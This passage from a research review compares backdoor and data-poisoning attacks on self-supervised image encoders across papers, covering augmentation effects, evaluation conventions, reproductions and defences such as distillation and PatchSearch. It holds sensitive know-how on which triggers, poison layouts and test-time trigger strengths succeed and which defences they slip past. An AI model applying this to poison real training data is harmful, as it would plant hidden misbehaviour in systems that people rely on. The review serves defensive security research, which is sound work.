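| Random cropping only | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Everything except random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Localized cropping, region 10% larger | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| Localized cropping, region 20% larger | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized cropping, region 30% larger | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Localized cropping, region 50% larger | 61.0% | 84.1% |

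Without random cropping, the ASR was no higher than the 2.2% of a clean encoder trained the same way. Clean accuracy also fell by half, but poor encoder quality is unlikely to explain the low ASR. An encoder trained with random cropping alone was also poor, yet its ASR was 69.3%, and localized cropping nearly eliminated the backdoor in a much better encoder.

In the localized series, the attack also recovered abruptly as the region grew. Enlarging the region by 30% instead of 20% restored about two points of accuracy but raised the ASR to 17.1%, and at 50% both were close to their standard values. A developer who chose the setting for accuracy alone would probably get little protection. ContrastiveCrop gave no protection, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its main-content region containing both the trigger and the object.

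Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they removed random cropping from SimCLR. PoisonedEncoder's success rate dropped from 80% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 10% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images. Accuracy on a separate classification task fell from about 72% to 39% and from 64% to 38%, respectively. Since both experiments used composite attacks, neither shows how much SSL-Backdoor or CTRL depends on cropping.

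### Recipes with many crops, masking or mixing

DINOv3's ten crops per image resemble standard random cropping more than localized cropping, so they offer no obvious protection against composites. Two experiments come close to testing this kind of recipe. Zhang and colleagues attacked SwAV, which popularized adding several small crops to two large ones. They followed its official augmentations and reported a high ASR for CorruptEncoder. Wang and colleagues attacked MoCo v3 and DINO, the 2021 predecessor of DINOv3, on ImageNet-100. Their no-label attacks worked on both, and choosing which images to poison with a contrastive method worked much better than choosing them by clustering.

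DINO's usual recipe also combines large and small crops, so these results make it unlikely that using many crops is enough to stop poisoning. They don't show whether it strengthens or weakens an attack. To test that, researchers would have to train the same method on the same poisoned images with two crops and with ten. They would also have to keep the total number of processed views equal, because using ten crops per image increases the amount of training per epoch.

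Masking is harder to judge from these experiments. In the i-CutMix test, black rectangles covering part of the image left the patch backdoor almost intact, which suggests that hiding areas alone doesn't protect a method that matches views. But the test didn't include DINOv3's hidden-patch objective, which could weaken the link between trigger and class or provide another way to learn it.

Mixing has the best evidence of protection, but Tejankar and colleagues tested it against small patches, whereas CTRL's faint pattern covers the whole image. If i-CutMix works by making the encoder rely less on small areas, the encoder could still detect CTRL's pattern. If it works by moving triggers onto other images, it might weaken CTRL too, because almost any pasted piece of a poisoned image would contain some of the pattern. Training on CTRL's poisoned images with and without i-CutMix would test both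 the defence and these two explanations.

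## How the evaluation protocol changes the measured success

Architecture, training method and augmentation all change the encoder. After pretraining, researchers also choose how many labels to give the classifier, whether to fine-tune the encoder, and how strong a trigger to put on the test images. These choices can change an attack's measured success even when the poisoned training images stay the same.

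| Attack and encoder | Change in the evaluation | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, MoCo v2 | 10% of labels instead of 1% | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| SSL-Backdoor, BYOL | 10% of labels instead of 1% | 29.1% | 37.8% |
| SSL-Backdoor, MSF | 10% of labels instead of 1% | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| SSL-Backdoor, ViT-B with MoCo v3 | Fine-tuning instead of a linear probe | 34.5% | 13.9% |
| CTRL, SimCLR, trigger magnitude 50 | Fine-tuning instead of a small classifier | 67.3% | 65.1% |
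| CTRL, SimCLR, trigger magnitude 100 | Fine-tuning instead of a small classifier | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| CTRL, SimCLR | Test-time trigger magnitude 250 instead of 50 | 36% | 99% |

### More labels for the probe

Saha and colleagues trained linear probes on 1% and on 10% of the ImageNet-100 labels, or about 13 and 130 images per class. With more labels, the average number of false positives rose from 461 to 606 for MoCo v2, from 1,442 to 1,872 for BYOL and from 830 to 1,491 for MSF. The clean encoders put only 13 to 23 triggered images in the target class with either share of labels, so the increase must come from the poison.

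The extra labels made the classifiers better at recognizing ordinary images but hardly helped with triggered ones. For the poisoned BYOL encoders, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.7% on ordinary images and only from 38.9% to 40.2% on triggered images. A clean BYOL encoder gained 13 points on triggered images.

A likely reason is that a probe fitted to 13 images per class has imprecise weights. With more images, its weights for "Rottweiler" more closely match the features of Rottweilers, which the poison has linked to the trigger. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for CTRL, whose attack success rate (ASR) also rose and became more stable as they added labels. In the ImageNet-100 experiments, the number of weight updates may also have contributed, since ten times the data meant ten times as many updates if the probes trained for the same number of epochs.

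The changes behind these averages varied widely between classes. False positives rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of training method and target class, and fell in the other seven. Rottweilers account for more than half of MoCo v2's increase, and without them its average would have risen only from 461 to 528. The ASR rose from 12.3% to 68.3% for MSF with geese as the target class, but fell from 18.5% to 8.7% for BYOL with ambulances.

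Even so, the easiest targets mostly remained the easiest. The correlation between the rankings at 1% and 10% of the labels is 0.90 for MoCo v2, 0.82 for BYOL and 0.69 for MSF. In later experiments by Tejankar and colleagues, the BYOL ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the original one. The encoders themselves probably caused most of that disagreement, since a tenfold change in labels disturbed the BYOL ranking much less. The later team changed other parts of the probe recipe too, so this isn't certain.

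A developer with hundreds of labeled images per class would probably face a stronger backdoor than the usual results with 1% of the labels suggest, at least if the encoder's weights stay fixed.

### Fixed encoders and fine-tuning

A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, including its response to the trigger, whereas fine-tuning also updates the encoder. Fine-tuning on clean labeled images doesn't directly teach the encoder to ignore the trigger, but it does adjust weights that process both the trigger and ordinary images. This can weaken the link between trigger and class, since the poisoned images that reinforced it during pretraining are gone. A backdoor that shares features with the real class may still survive because the classifier needs those features.

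In the ViT-B experiment by Tejankar and colleagues, fine-tuning cut false positives from 1,709 to 686 and raised accuracy on triggered images from 46.9% to 63.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose much less, from 70.6% to 72.2%. The 686 false positives were still far more than the 18 that the same classifier produced on images without the trigger.

That experiment used only 1% of the labels, or about 1,270 images, and longer fine-tuning on more data might remove more of the backdoor. In the same paper, a masked autoencoder produced 98 false positives after fine-tuning on 1% of the labels and 40 after fine-tuning on 10%. Extra labels may therefore strengthen a backdoor in a fixed encoder but weaken it in a fine-tuned one. The masked autoencoder's backdoor was already weak, so researchers should repeat this test on a contrastive encoder.

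Fine-tuning isn't always a practical defence. Tejankar and colleagues point out that a very high learning rate could erase more of the backdoor, but would make the encoder forget useful features and overfit the small labeled dataset. Users would also need to store a separate copy of the encoder for each task.

CTRL survived fine-tuning better. Its ASR fell by about 15 points at trigger magnitude 100 and by only two at magnitude 50. The difference from the ViT-B result could come from the trigger, the architecture, the training method or the fine-tuning recipe, since all four differed.

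Li and colleagues evaluate CTRL by default with a two-layer classifier with 128 hidden units, rather than a linear probe. If it takes all 512 features of a ResNet-18, this classifier has about 67,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, compared with 5,130 for a linear probe. It can use combinations of features that a linear probe can't. Li and colleagues don't compare the two on the same encoder, so some of the gap between CTRL and attacks scored with linear probes could come from the classifier.

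They also trained this classifier on 50 test images per class, which is 5% of the test set for CIFAR-10 but half of it for CIFAR-100. Half of the triggered CIFAR-100 images were therefore altered copies of images the classifier had already learned to label correctly, which may have lowered the measured ASR.

### Stronger triggers at test time

An attacker using CTRL can put a weak trigger on the training images and a stronger one on the test images. Li and colleagues trained with a trigger of magnitude 50 and then varied only the magnitude of the test-time trigger. The attack success rate rose from 36% at magnitude 50 to 99% at magnitude 250. Clean accuracy couldn't change, because the encoder and classifier were the same throughout.

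Once an encoder has linked the trigger to the class, the mixing formula implies that a stronger test-time trigger (a larger α) brings images closer to that class. A stronger trigger in training also changes the encoder, and can stop it from forming the link at all. This could explain why CTRL stops working when the trigger becomes too strong, since that experiment strengthened the trigger in training as well as at test time.

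The 99% result weakens the claim that the attack is stealthy. Li and colleagues describe the poisoned training images as nearly indistinguishable from clean ones, but those images contain the weak trigger, at magnitude 50. At magnitude 250, which produced the 99% result, the pattern changes each pixel about five times as much, and the squared difference from the original image is about 25 times as large. With the weak trigger, the success rate is either 36% or 67.3%, depending on which of the paper's two results is right.

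An attack that uses a weak trigger in training and a stronger, visible one at test time can still do harm. Someone checking the training data would see only the weak one, and in a fully automated system, nobody may look at the test images. If a doctor or content moderator examines each image, however, the visible pattern could reveal the attack. Papers should therefore report separately how visible the trigger is in training and at test time, and give the success rate for each test-time strength.

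The strongest setting, a trigger magnitude of 250, also needs a clean-encoder control. Clean encoders had success rates of 9.9% to 12.2% on CIFAR-10 in the CTRL experiments, but the paper doesn't say how strong the trigger was in those tests. Without a control at magnitude 250, it isn't clear how much of the 99% success rate comes from the poison.

### Clean baselines and denominators

Tejankar and colleagues tested clean BYOL encoders on ImageNet-100 with square triggers of different sizes. Accuracy was 65.7% without a trigger, 60.6% with a 50-pixel square and 45.6% with a 100-pixel square. False positives for Rottweilers fell from about 29 without a trigger to 24 with the smaller square and 15 with the larger one. The large square evidently hid useful parts of the picture without making it look more like a Rottweiler.

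On CIFAR-10, an 8-pixel square cut a clean encoder's accuracy from 79.2% to 54.3% and raised its false positives for "airplane" from 205 to 741. With a poisoned encoder, there were 6,187 false positives.

The paper converts these counts to success rates of 7.4% and 61.9%, which means it divides by all 10,000 test images. Only 9,000 of them can be false positives, since the other 1,000 are airplanes. For ImageNet-100, the same paper divides by the 4,950 non-target images. Other papers, including the one on CTRL, also count target-class images that stay in their class as successes. The three conventions give quite different results on the same CIFAR-10 predictions.

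| Convention | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| False positives ÷ 9,000 non-target images | 8.2% | 68.7% |
| False positives ÷ all 10,000 images | 7.4% | 61.9% |
| All images assigned to "airplane" ÷ all 10,000 images | at most 17.4% | at most 71.9% |

The figures in the last row are upper limits because they assume that every airplane stays in its class.

The first convention is the easiest to interpret, because a perfect attack scores 100% and a classifier that never wrongly chooses the target class scores zero. A report should then subtract the clean encoder's rate, c, from the poisoned encoder's rate, p. Here the difference is 60.5 percentage points. It can also estimate how many of the remaining images the backdoor moved:

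$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}=\frac{0.687-0.082}{1-0.082}\approx 0.66$$

By this estimate, the backdoor captured about 66% of the images that a clean encoder would not have put in the target class. The estimate assumes that the poisoned encoder would also put in the target class the images that the clean encoder misclassified as that class. Comparing the two encoders' predictions image by image would test that assumption.

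Subtracting the clean encoder's false positives matters most for weak attacks. With BYOL and vacuum cleaners as the target class, Saha and colleagues counted 289 false positives for the poisoned encoder, an ASR of 5.8%. But their clean encoder produced 126 with the same trigger and 109 without it. Subtracting the 126 leaves 163 false positives, or 3.3% of the non-target images. With BYOL and gas masks, the clean encoder produced 70 false positives and the poisoned one 3,682, so subtraction hardly changes the result.

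A very high baseline limits how much of poisoning's effect a study can measure. If a trigger already moves 80% of images into the target class on a clean encoder, poisoning can add at most 20 percentage points. A small difference could mean either that the poison did little or that there was too little room to measure its effect. A weaker version of the trigger that has little effect on clean encoders would be a better test.

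The baseline also varies by chance. Saha and colleagues appear to have used a single clean encoder per training method for all ten targets, since its accuracy on ordinary images is the same for every target. One clean encoder is enough when the poisoned encoder produces thousands of false positives, but a weak effect should be compared with several clean pretraining runs.

### Classifiers for another dataset

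Most of these experiments train the classifier on the same classes as the encoder, and usually on the same dataset, but people who download an encoder often have quite different images to classify. To test that situation, Tejankar and colleagues pretrained BYOL encoders on ImageNet-100 and used them to classify Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes.

The pretraining data included 700 poisoned photographs of one dish, about 0.55% of the total. Across four target dishes, the poisoned encoders produced an average of 3,127 false positives among 5,000 non-target images, compared with 28 for the clean encoder. This is an attack success rate of about 63%, with a range from 43% for panna cotta to 86% for deviled eggs. Clean accuracy stayed at about 48%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

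The 63% is higher than the 42% average for BYOL on ImageNet-100, but this doesn't mean backdoors become stronger on a new dataset. Every photograph the researchers added to the pretraining data had the trigger, whereas only half of the target images did in the ImageNet-100 experiments. The probe also had 700 labeled images per class instead of about 13, and more labels usually made this attack more successful.

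More importantly, the 700 poisoned photographs came from the downstream dataset. According to the paper, they were altered copies of all the training photographs of the target dish, and the probe was then trained on the originals. The Food101 test therefore assumes an attacker who knows which dish to target and has the same photographs that the victim will later label. Saha and colleagues had kept such overlaps out of their evaluation. A harder test would use steak photographs from another source for the poison and keep all of Food101 out of pretraining.

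How much an attacker needs to know seems to depend on the attack. Dai and colleagues rate CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder as highly sensitive to the downstream task, but describe CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment as independent of it.

If the downstream dataset doesn't contain the target class, the usual attack success rate is undefined, so Li and colleagues measured lost accuracy instead. After pretraining with CTRL's poison on CIFAR-100, a SimCLR encoder classified 55.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 20.5% of triggered ones. When the target was "truck" and the new dataset had no such class, triggered images were often classified as related classes such as "bus" and "train". The backdoor can apparently cause harm even when its original target is absent. But the comparison doesn't include a clean encoder, and a trigger can do considerable damage without any poisoning, as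 shown by the 25-point drop that an 8-pixel square caused on CIFAR-10.

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) describes an attack that changes an encoder's weights directly instead of poisoning the data, but the evaluation problem is the same. Food101 has no trucks, so the researchers added truck photographs from another dataset before training the linear probe. The attack then succeeded 97.9% of the time. This is a good test of whether the encoder links the trigger to trucks, but a real food classifier would have no truck class, and the result doesn't predict which dish it would output.

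### Measures other than classification

Some effects of poisoning are visible in the features before anyone trains a classifier. In the nearest-neighbour test of CTRL, the share of neighbours from the target class began to fall while the ASR was still high. Li and colleagues suggest that triggered images can move away from the target class before they cross a classifier's boundary. An image search that returns the nearest neighbours could therefore stop being vulnerable at a trigger strength that still causes a classifier to misclassify images.

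Dai and colleagues measured how tightly triggered images cluster, regardless of what the images originally showed. They found this clustering even where the ASR was low, and propose using four of the six attacks as watermarks, so that a dataset's owner can check whether somebody trained an encoder on it. A watermark needs only a small but reliable statistical difference, while an attacker needs the system to make a particular mistake. The poison may therefore have changed the encoder even when the ASR is low, though a detectable cluster doesn't prove that the encoder is dangerous.

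*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) concerns systems that group images without labels. It notes that earlier studies usually judged poisoned encoders by downstream classification or object detection, so they may miss effects on the groups. A useful measure for such a system would be the share of triggered images that join the target group, compared with the share for a clean encoder.

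Object detection and segmentation also need their own measures. A classifier typically uses one set of features for the whole image, while a segmentation system uses features for each small region. A trigger in one corner might change labels only in nearby regions or across the whole image. A linear probe's ASR doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Researchers could measure both by counting the wrongly labeled pixels at different distances from the trigger.

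The linear probe has remained standard even in research motivated by larger systems. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) discusses encoders as components of large multimodal models but scores its poisoned self-supervised encoders with linear probes. Its experiments use vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them, mainly to supply captions for the defence. None of these models uses any of the poisoned self-supervised encoders.

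A vision-language model could respond to the trigger in ways a probe can't measure. If the trigger's features resemble those of a Rottweiler, the model might describe a dog that isn't there, or it might rely on other features and describe the scene correctly. To test this, researchers could connect a clean and a poisoned encoder to the same language model, train both systems on the same clean captions, and count how often each mentions the target when the trigger is present.

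## Reproductions by other research groups

Success rates depend heavily on the encoder, the training recipe and the scoring, so figures from separate papers are hard to compare. A better test is for one group to run several attacks under the same conditions, especially if it invented none of them. Dai and colleagues did this in May 2026 with six attacks. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, poisoned 1% of the images and used "truck" as the target class. They also ran four of the attacks on ImageNet-100.

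| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | near chance |
| CTRL | 97.9% SimCLR, 93.2% SimSiam, about 66% BYOL, chance with MoCo v2 | near chance |
| BLTO | 90.8% to 92.8% | about 10 points lower, with large swings during training |
| Noisy Alignment | above 88% with every method, nearly 100% with SimCLR and BYOL | nearly 100%, but about 85% with MoCo v2 |
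| PoisonedEncoder | chance | not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | chance | not tested |

Noisy Alignment has the best independent support. Its inventors, Chen and colleagues, reported attack success rates of 72.6% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10, probably with 2,500 poisoned images. Dai and colleagues reran the attack with about 500 and got higher rates. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, the two groups got almost the same rate (84.8% and about 85%), but with SimCLR the rate was 64.8% in the original and nearly 100% in the rerun. The layout of the composite images might explain the SimCLR difference, since Chen and colleagues arranged the two photographs at random and Dai and colleagues describe a single arrangement. But a single arrangement had also worked better with MoCo v2, so the MoCo v2 rate should have been higher in the rerun too.

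BLTO's scores were also reproduced, but this doesn't show that the poison caused them. Dai and colleagues compared the success rates with random guessing, and Chen and colleagues had found that BLTO's CIFAR-10 triggers also work on clean encoders. The watermark tests in the rerun raise the same doubt about ImageNet-100. These tests measure how much more similar the features of different images become when they all contain the trigger. BLTO's "nautilus" trigger had 29% to 55% as much effect on encoders trained on CIFAR-10, where it never appeared, as on the ImageNet-100 encoders poisoned with it. For Noisy Alignment, the figure was about 4% at most. A clean ImageNet-100 encoder would be a better control, but BLTO's trigger clearly has some of its effect without poisoning.

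Some of the watermark results are hard to reconcile with the high success rates. If 90% of triggered images receive the label "truck", at least 81% of random pairs must share a label. Ordinary images spread evenly over nine classes would share a label in about 11% of pairs, so the trigger should raise agreement by about 0.7. Dai and colleagues report increases of only 0.11 to 0.17 for BLTO on CIFAR-10. For Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2, they report a decrease of 0.21, which is impossible if agreement started at 0.11. They may have calculated label agreement differently from their stated formula, or used a classifier that responded less to the trigger. The similarity of class probabilities rises strongly for Noisy Alignment, by between 0.35 and 0.84, but by only 0.14 to 0.20 for BLTO.

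### SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100

Several groups have run SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, which makes it the best case for comparing one attack across papers.

| Group | Training method | Trigger's share of the image | Poison rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | MoCo v2 | 5% | 0.5% | 50.1% | 9.3% |
| Tejankar and colleagues | MoCo v2 | 5% | 0.5% | 50.0% | 14.2% |
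| Zhang and colleagues | MoCo v2 | about 3% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 5.5% |
| Li and colleagues | SimCLR | 0.6% | 1% | 40.7% | 10.2% |
| Li and colleagues | BYOL | 0.6% | 1% | 43.3% | 7.6% |
| Li and colleagues | SimSiam | 0.6% | 1% | 38.9% | 5.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | all four methods | below 2% | – | 33–53% | near chance |

The papers in the first two rows share two researchers, the pretraining code, the triggers and the target classes, so they don't come from independent groups. Comparing them still shows how well the result repeats when very little changes. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but false positives rose from 653 to 1,599 for American lobsters and from 458 to 1,094 for Rottweilers. These two classes account for about two thirds of the increase in the average. Ambulances had 103 false positives both times. A paired test over the ten classes gives a p-value of about 0.05, so chance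 could plausibly explain the gap between 9.3% and 14.2%.

Zhang and colleagues' 5.5% success rate is also compatible with the original result. They used the same MoCo v2 code and settings but tested a single target class, the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, with a 40-pixel trigger instead of a 50-pixel one. In the original experiments, four of the ten classes had success rates below 5.5%. Zhang and colleagues also trained their classifier on 10% of the labels, which usually strengthens this attack, so their result is somewhat low but not unusual.

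Zhang and colleagues then attacked four classes from a different set of 100 ImageNet classes, with success rates between 8% and 18.3%. In those runs, every picture of the target class in the pretraining data was poisoned, so the encoder never saw the class without the trigger. The success rate was only 4.6% when the target was a pet breed and 1% when it was a flower. The pet and flower datasets may not have enough pictures of one class to supply 650 poisoned images, so Zhang and colleagues duplicated the ones they had. These two results are therefore weak evidence about how the attack transfers to other tasks.

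The near-chance rates on ImageNet-100 in the rerun by Dai and colleagues probably come from a very small trigger. They kept the patch at its CIFAR-10 size when they moved to images 224 pixels wide, and they suggest that it may need to grow with the image. Even a patch as large as a whole CIFAR-10 picture would cover only 2% of such an image, whereas the patch in the original attack by Saha and colleagues covered 5%. The rerun shows that a tiny patch doesn't work, but it provides little evidence about the original attack.

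The size and position of the patch also matter on CIFAR-10. With BYOL, Dai and colleagues reached a success rate of about 39% and Li and colleagues 46.2%, both by poisoning 1% of the images. Tejankar and colleagues poisoned half as many, yet 68.7% of non-target images ended up in the target class. Their 8-pixel patch covered 6% of the picture, compared with 2.4% for the 5-pixel patch of Li and colleagues, although the target class may also have contributed to the higher rate. When Li and colleagues fixed their patch in the lower right corner instead of placing it at random, the success rate fell to between 10.5% and 11.2% with all three training methods, so the position of the trigger alone can make a reproduction fail completely.

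### The claim of a 2% success rate

Li and colleagues state in their paper introducing CTRL that SSL-Backdoor succeeds at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100. The original table doesn't support this. Average success rates for the three view-matching methods ranged from 9.3% to 29.1%, and only three of the thirty combinations of method and class were at or below 2%. Li and colleagues' own reruns gave 5.5% to 10.2%.

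The figure might come from a different experiment in the same paper. When Saha and colleagues targeted Rottweilers among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 1,013 of 49,950 images (2.0%) became false positives. Their averages for the masked autoencoder, Jigsaw and RotNet on ImageNet-100 were also below 2%, but the attack was not expected to work on these methods.

The error makes CTRL look like a larger advance than it was. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, CTRL's 20.4% is ten times the quoted 2% but only twice the 10.2% that Li and colleagues measured when they ran SSL-Backdoor themselves. The improvement was larger with BYOL (from 7.6% to 37.9%) and SimSiam (from 5.5% to 39.2%). But the original SSL-Backdoor experiments had averaged 29.1% with BYOL, using half the poison rate, larger images and a larger patch.

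Zhang and colleagues make a milder version of the same mistake. They convert the original false-positive counts and write that SSL-Backdoor's success rate is below 10%, which is correct for the MoCo v2 average but not for BYOL or MSF.

### CTRL across papers

CTRL's results vary more between groups than SSL-Backdoor's.

| Group | Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo or MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
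| Li and colleagues (inventors) | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | – |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | – | – | 26.8% |
| Li and colleagues (inventors) | ImageNet-100, 64 pixels | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | – | – | – | 28.8% |
| Dai and colleagues | ImageNet-100, 224 pixels | near chance | near chance | near chance | near chance |

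The 26.8% assumes that Sun and colleagues swapped the values of two tables.

On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues confirmed the attack with all three methods that its inventors had used. Clean accuracy was similar in both papers, at about 80% for SimCLR, so encoder quality doesn't complicate the comparison. The higher success rates in the rerun could come from longer training, chance or the strength of the test-time trigger. Longer training alone may not explain them, because when Li and colleagues trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, BYOL mostly stayed above 80%, compared with about 66% after 600 epochs in the rerun.

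The failure with MoCo v2 is harder to explain. Dai and colleagues suggest that MoCo v2's momentum mechanism, which trains the encoder against a slowly updated copy of itself, may make it less sensitive to CTRL's faint pattern. But CTRL worked with BYOL, which also uses a slowly updated copy. Zhang and colleagues reached 28.8% with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, compared with 0.4% for a clean encoder. For four other target classes, they reached between 19.3% and 37.8%. CTRL can therefore work with MoCo v2, at least with a strong enough trigger. Zhang and colleagues set the trigger's magnitude to 200, while the inventors' default is 50 in training and 100 at test time.

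Trigger strength could also explain the near-chance results on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues used LPIPS, a score based on a neural network's features, to measure how different the poisoned images look from the originals. The score was 0.093 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.00006 on ImageNet-100, so the pattern had almost disappeared. They point out that a fixed change in the frequency pattern becomes diluted in a larger image. If the change is spread over the whole image, its effect on each pixel is inversely proportional to the image's width, so it is seven times smaller at 224 pixels than at 32. The failure is good evidence that CTRL's default settings don't work on larger images, but a stronger trigger might.

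Poor encoders could also have contributed. In the rerun, clean MoCo v2 encoders reached only 37.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100 after 600 epochs, with a classifier trained on 20% of the data. Saha and colleagues got 62.2% after 200 epochs with 10% of the labels, so the rerun's MoCo v2 training was evidently far from its best. Poor training can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Alignment succeeded about 85% of the time with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100.

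### Why PoisonedEncoder scores 1% or 77%

On ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues found success rates of 1.0% to 1.4% for PoisonedEncoder, while Zhang and colleagues found 76.7%. Both groups counted success on any test image with the trigger, but their training images differed, which explains the gap. Li and colleagues used the main version of the attack, which has no trigger, so their encoders could not learn to link the trigger to the target class, and their success rates were close to the 1% expected by chance with 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues added their trigger patch to the attack, which made it a backdoor attack.

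The 1% is therefore not a failed reproduction, and Li and colleagues themselves explain that the attack only targets specific inputs. But the 76.7% isn't independent confirmation either, because all three inventors of PoisonedEncoder also co-wrote the CorruptEncoder paper, which reports that result. The attack was also unreliable in their experiments, reaching 61% for Komondors but only 7.3% for Rottweilers with the second set of ImageNet classes. They attribute this to the backgrounds of the few reference photographs, which recur in many poisoned images, so the trigger can become linked to a background instead of the dog.

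Dai and colleagues probably got a chance-level result for the same reason as Li and colleagues. Dai's group describes an attack that joins chosen inputs to target-class photographs, with no trigger in the composites. If they ran it that way, it was bound to score about 10% on CIFAR-10.

### Why CorruptEncoder failed in the rerun

CorruptEncoder does put a trigger in its training images, so a missing trigger can't explain its failure. Dai and colleagues argue that CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder work only if the target class is missing from the pretraining data. They suggest that on CIFAR-10, thousands of ordinary truck pictures prevented the encoder from linking the trigger to trucks.

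Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the attack can succeed even when the pretraining data includes ordinary pictures of the target class. In one, they used the same 100 ImageNet classes for pretraining and for the classifier, so the encoder also learned from about 1,300 ordinary pictures of the target breed. CorruptEncoder still had an attack success rate of 96.2%. When the target class was absent from the pretraining set, its success rate was between 84.3% and 99.4% for four ImageNet classes and 72.1% for a pet breed. PoisonedEncoder succeeded more often with the target class present (76.7%) than with any of the absent classes (7.3% to 61%). Because the target classes differed, these comparisons don't show that ordinary pictures of the class help the attack.

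A weaker version of the argument might still hold, because a larger share of ordinary pictures of the target class could dilute the attack. CIFAR-10 had about ten such pictures for every poisoned image, compared with about two on ImageNet-100. However, Noisy Alignment worked on CIFAR-10 with the same target class and poison rate, and it also relies on crops that separate the trigger from the target. Ordinary truck pictures could even help CorruptEncoder, because the classifier has to recognize the attacker's reference objects as trucks.

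Image size is a more plausible cause. CorruptEncoder places an object on a background about twice as wide. If the composite must fit into 32 pixels, the truck gets only 16, and a crop of it contains very little detail. Composite attacks can still work at low resolution, since the trigger version of PoisonedEncoder reached 96.5% on CIFAR-10 encoders in its inventors' experiments. But CorruptEncoder's layout may work less well at that size than a layout that joins two full photographs.

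The cut-out objects may also have contributed to the failures. Zhang and colleagues used only three objects, each outlined by hand, and they warn that the attack can fail if the objects mostly have features common to several classes. Trucks and automobiles in CIFAR-10 share many features, and Dai and colleagues don't describe how they cut out their trucks. If all four training methods used the same poisoned images, one bad choice of trucks would have ruined all four tests, and the four failures would provide little more evidence than a single failure.

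An implementation error is also possible, and Dai and colleagues didn't run the test that would best reveal one. They dropped CorruptEncoder before moving to ImageNet-100, the dataset where its inventors had reported success. A single MoCo v2 run on that dataset with the original settings would take little compute. If it gave a rate near 96%, the failure on CIFAR-10 would be evidence about the attack's limits, but a rate near chance would put either the implementation or the original result in doubt.

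Dai and colleagues also criticize CorruptEncoder for requiring knowledge of the downstream task. The attacker must choose a class that the task will include, but doesn't need to know the other classes. Zhang and colleagues tested one poisoned encoder on three classification tasks that all included African hunting dogs, and the success rate was about 90% or higher each time. SSL-Backdoor also requires the attacker to choose a class in advance.

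### Defences tested on other attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested two defences that other groups had developed against SSL-Backdoor. One was the distillation method of Saha and colleagues. With clean images equal to 20% of the pretraining data, it cut CorruptEncoder's success rate from 89.9% to 1.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.2% to 58.7%. With 5%, the success rate was similar, but accuracy fell to 49.4%. The defence therefore worked against an attack it wasn't designed for, and it reduced accuracy less than in the original experiments, where accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6% with 25% clean images and to 32.1% with 5%.

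PatchSearch transferred less well, finding 83.7% of SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images but only 37.1% of CorruptEncoder's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the varied backgrounds around the trigger. When they replaced the patch with a large, faint pattern, PatchSearch found 2.7% of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 71.7% of the time. Tejankar and colleagues had warned that PatchSearch assumes a small patch. The high detection rates they reported for SSL-Backdoor are therefore a poor guide to how many poisoned images a developer would catch in other kinds of attack.

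### How often groups repeated pretraining

Few of these experiments measure how much the result depends on the random initialization of pretraining. Saha and colleagues trained one encoder for each combination of method, class and trigger, and Tejankar and colleagues repeated only the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues averaged three trials but did not state whether they repeated pretraining for each. They trained more than 220 encoders in total, which would be enough to repeat pretraining for the main results, but they report only averages.

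The rerun of six attacks seems to have used one encoder for each attack, dataset and training method. The watermark tests include four poisoned encoders per attack and dataset, one for each training method. With so few encoders, detecting all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%.

When Dai and colleagues added SSL-Backdoor's poison, SimSiam's clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 48.6% to 40.5% in a single run. They suggest that SimSiam is more sensitive to the patch because it has neither a slowly updated copy of the encoder nor a step that pushes different images apart. But the patch was so small that it barely created a backdoor, so it would be surprising if it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by eight points. An unlucky pretraining run is at least as likely an explanation, and repeating the clean and poisoned runs a few times would show whether the poison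 caused the drop.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing CTRL's poisoned images on CIFAR-100. At the stated poison rate, each should have picked the entire target class, so the results can be treated as repeats of one experiment and give a rough idea of how many are needed. Within each training method, the three success rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If chance alone caused that spread, the average of three runs would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, and the average of ten runs about 8. A single run is enough to distinguish CTRL's 97.9% success rate with SimCLR from its 10% with MoCo v2, but not to establish that CTRL works better with SimCLR than with SimSiam, where the rates in the rerun were 97.9% and 93.2%.

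## Tests on larger datasets and larger encoders

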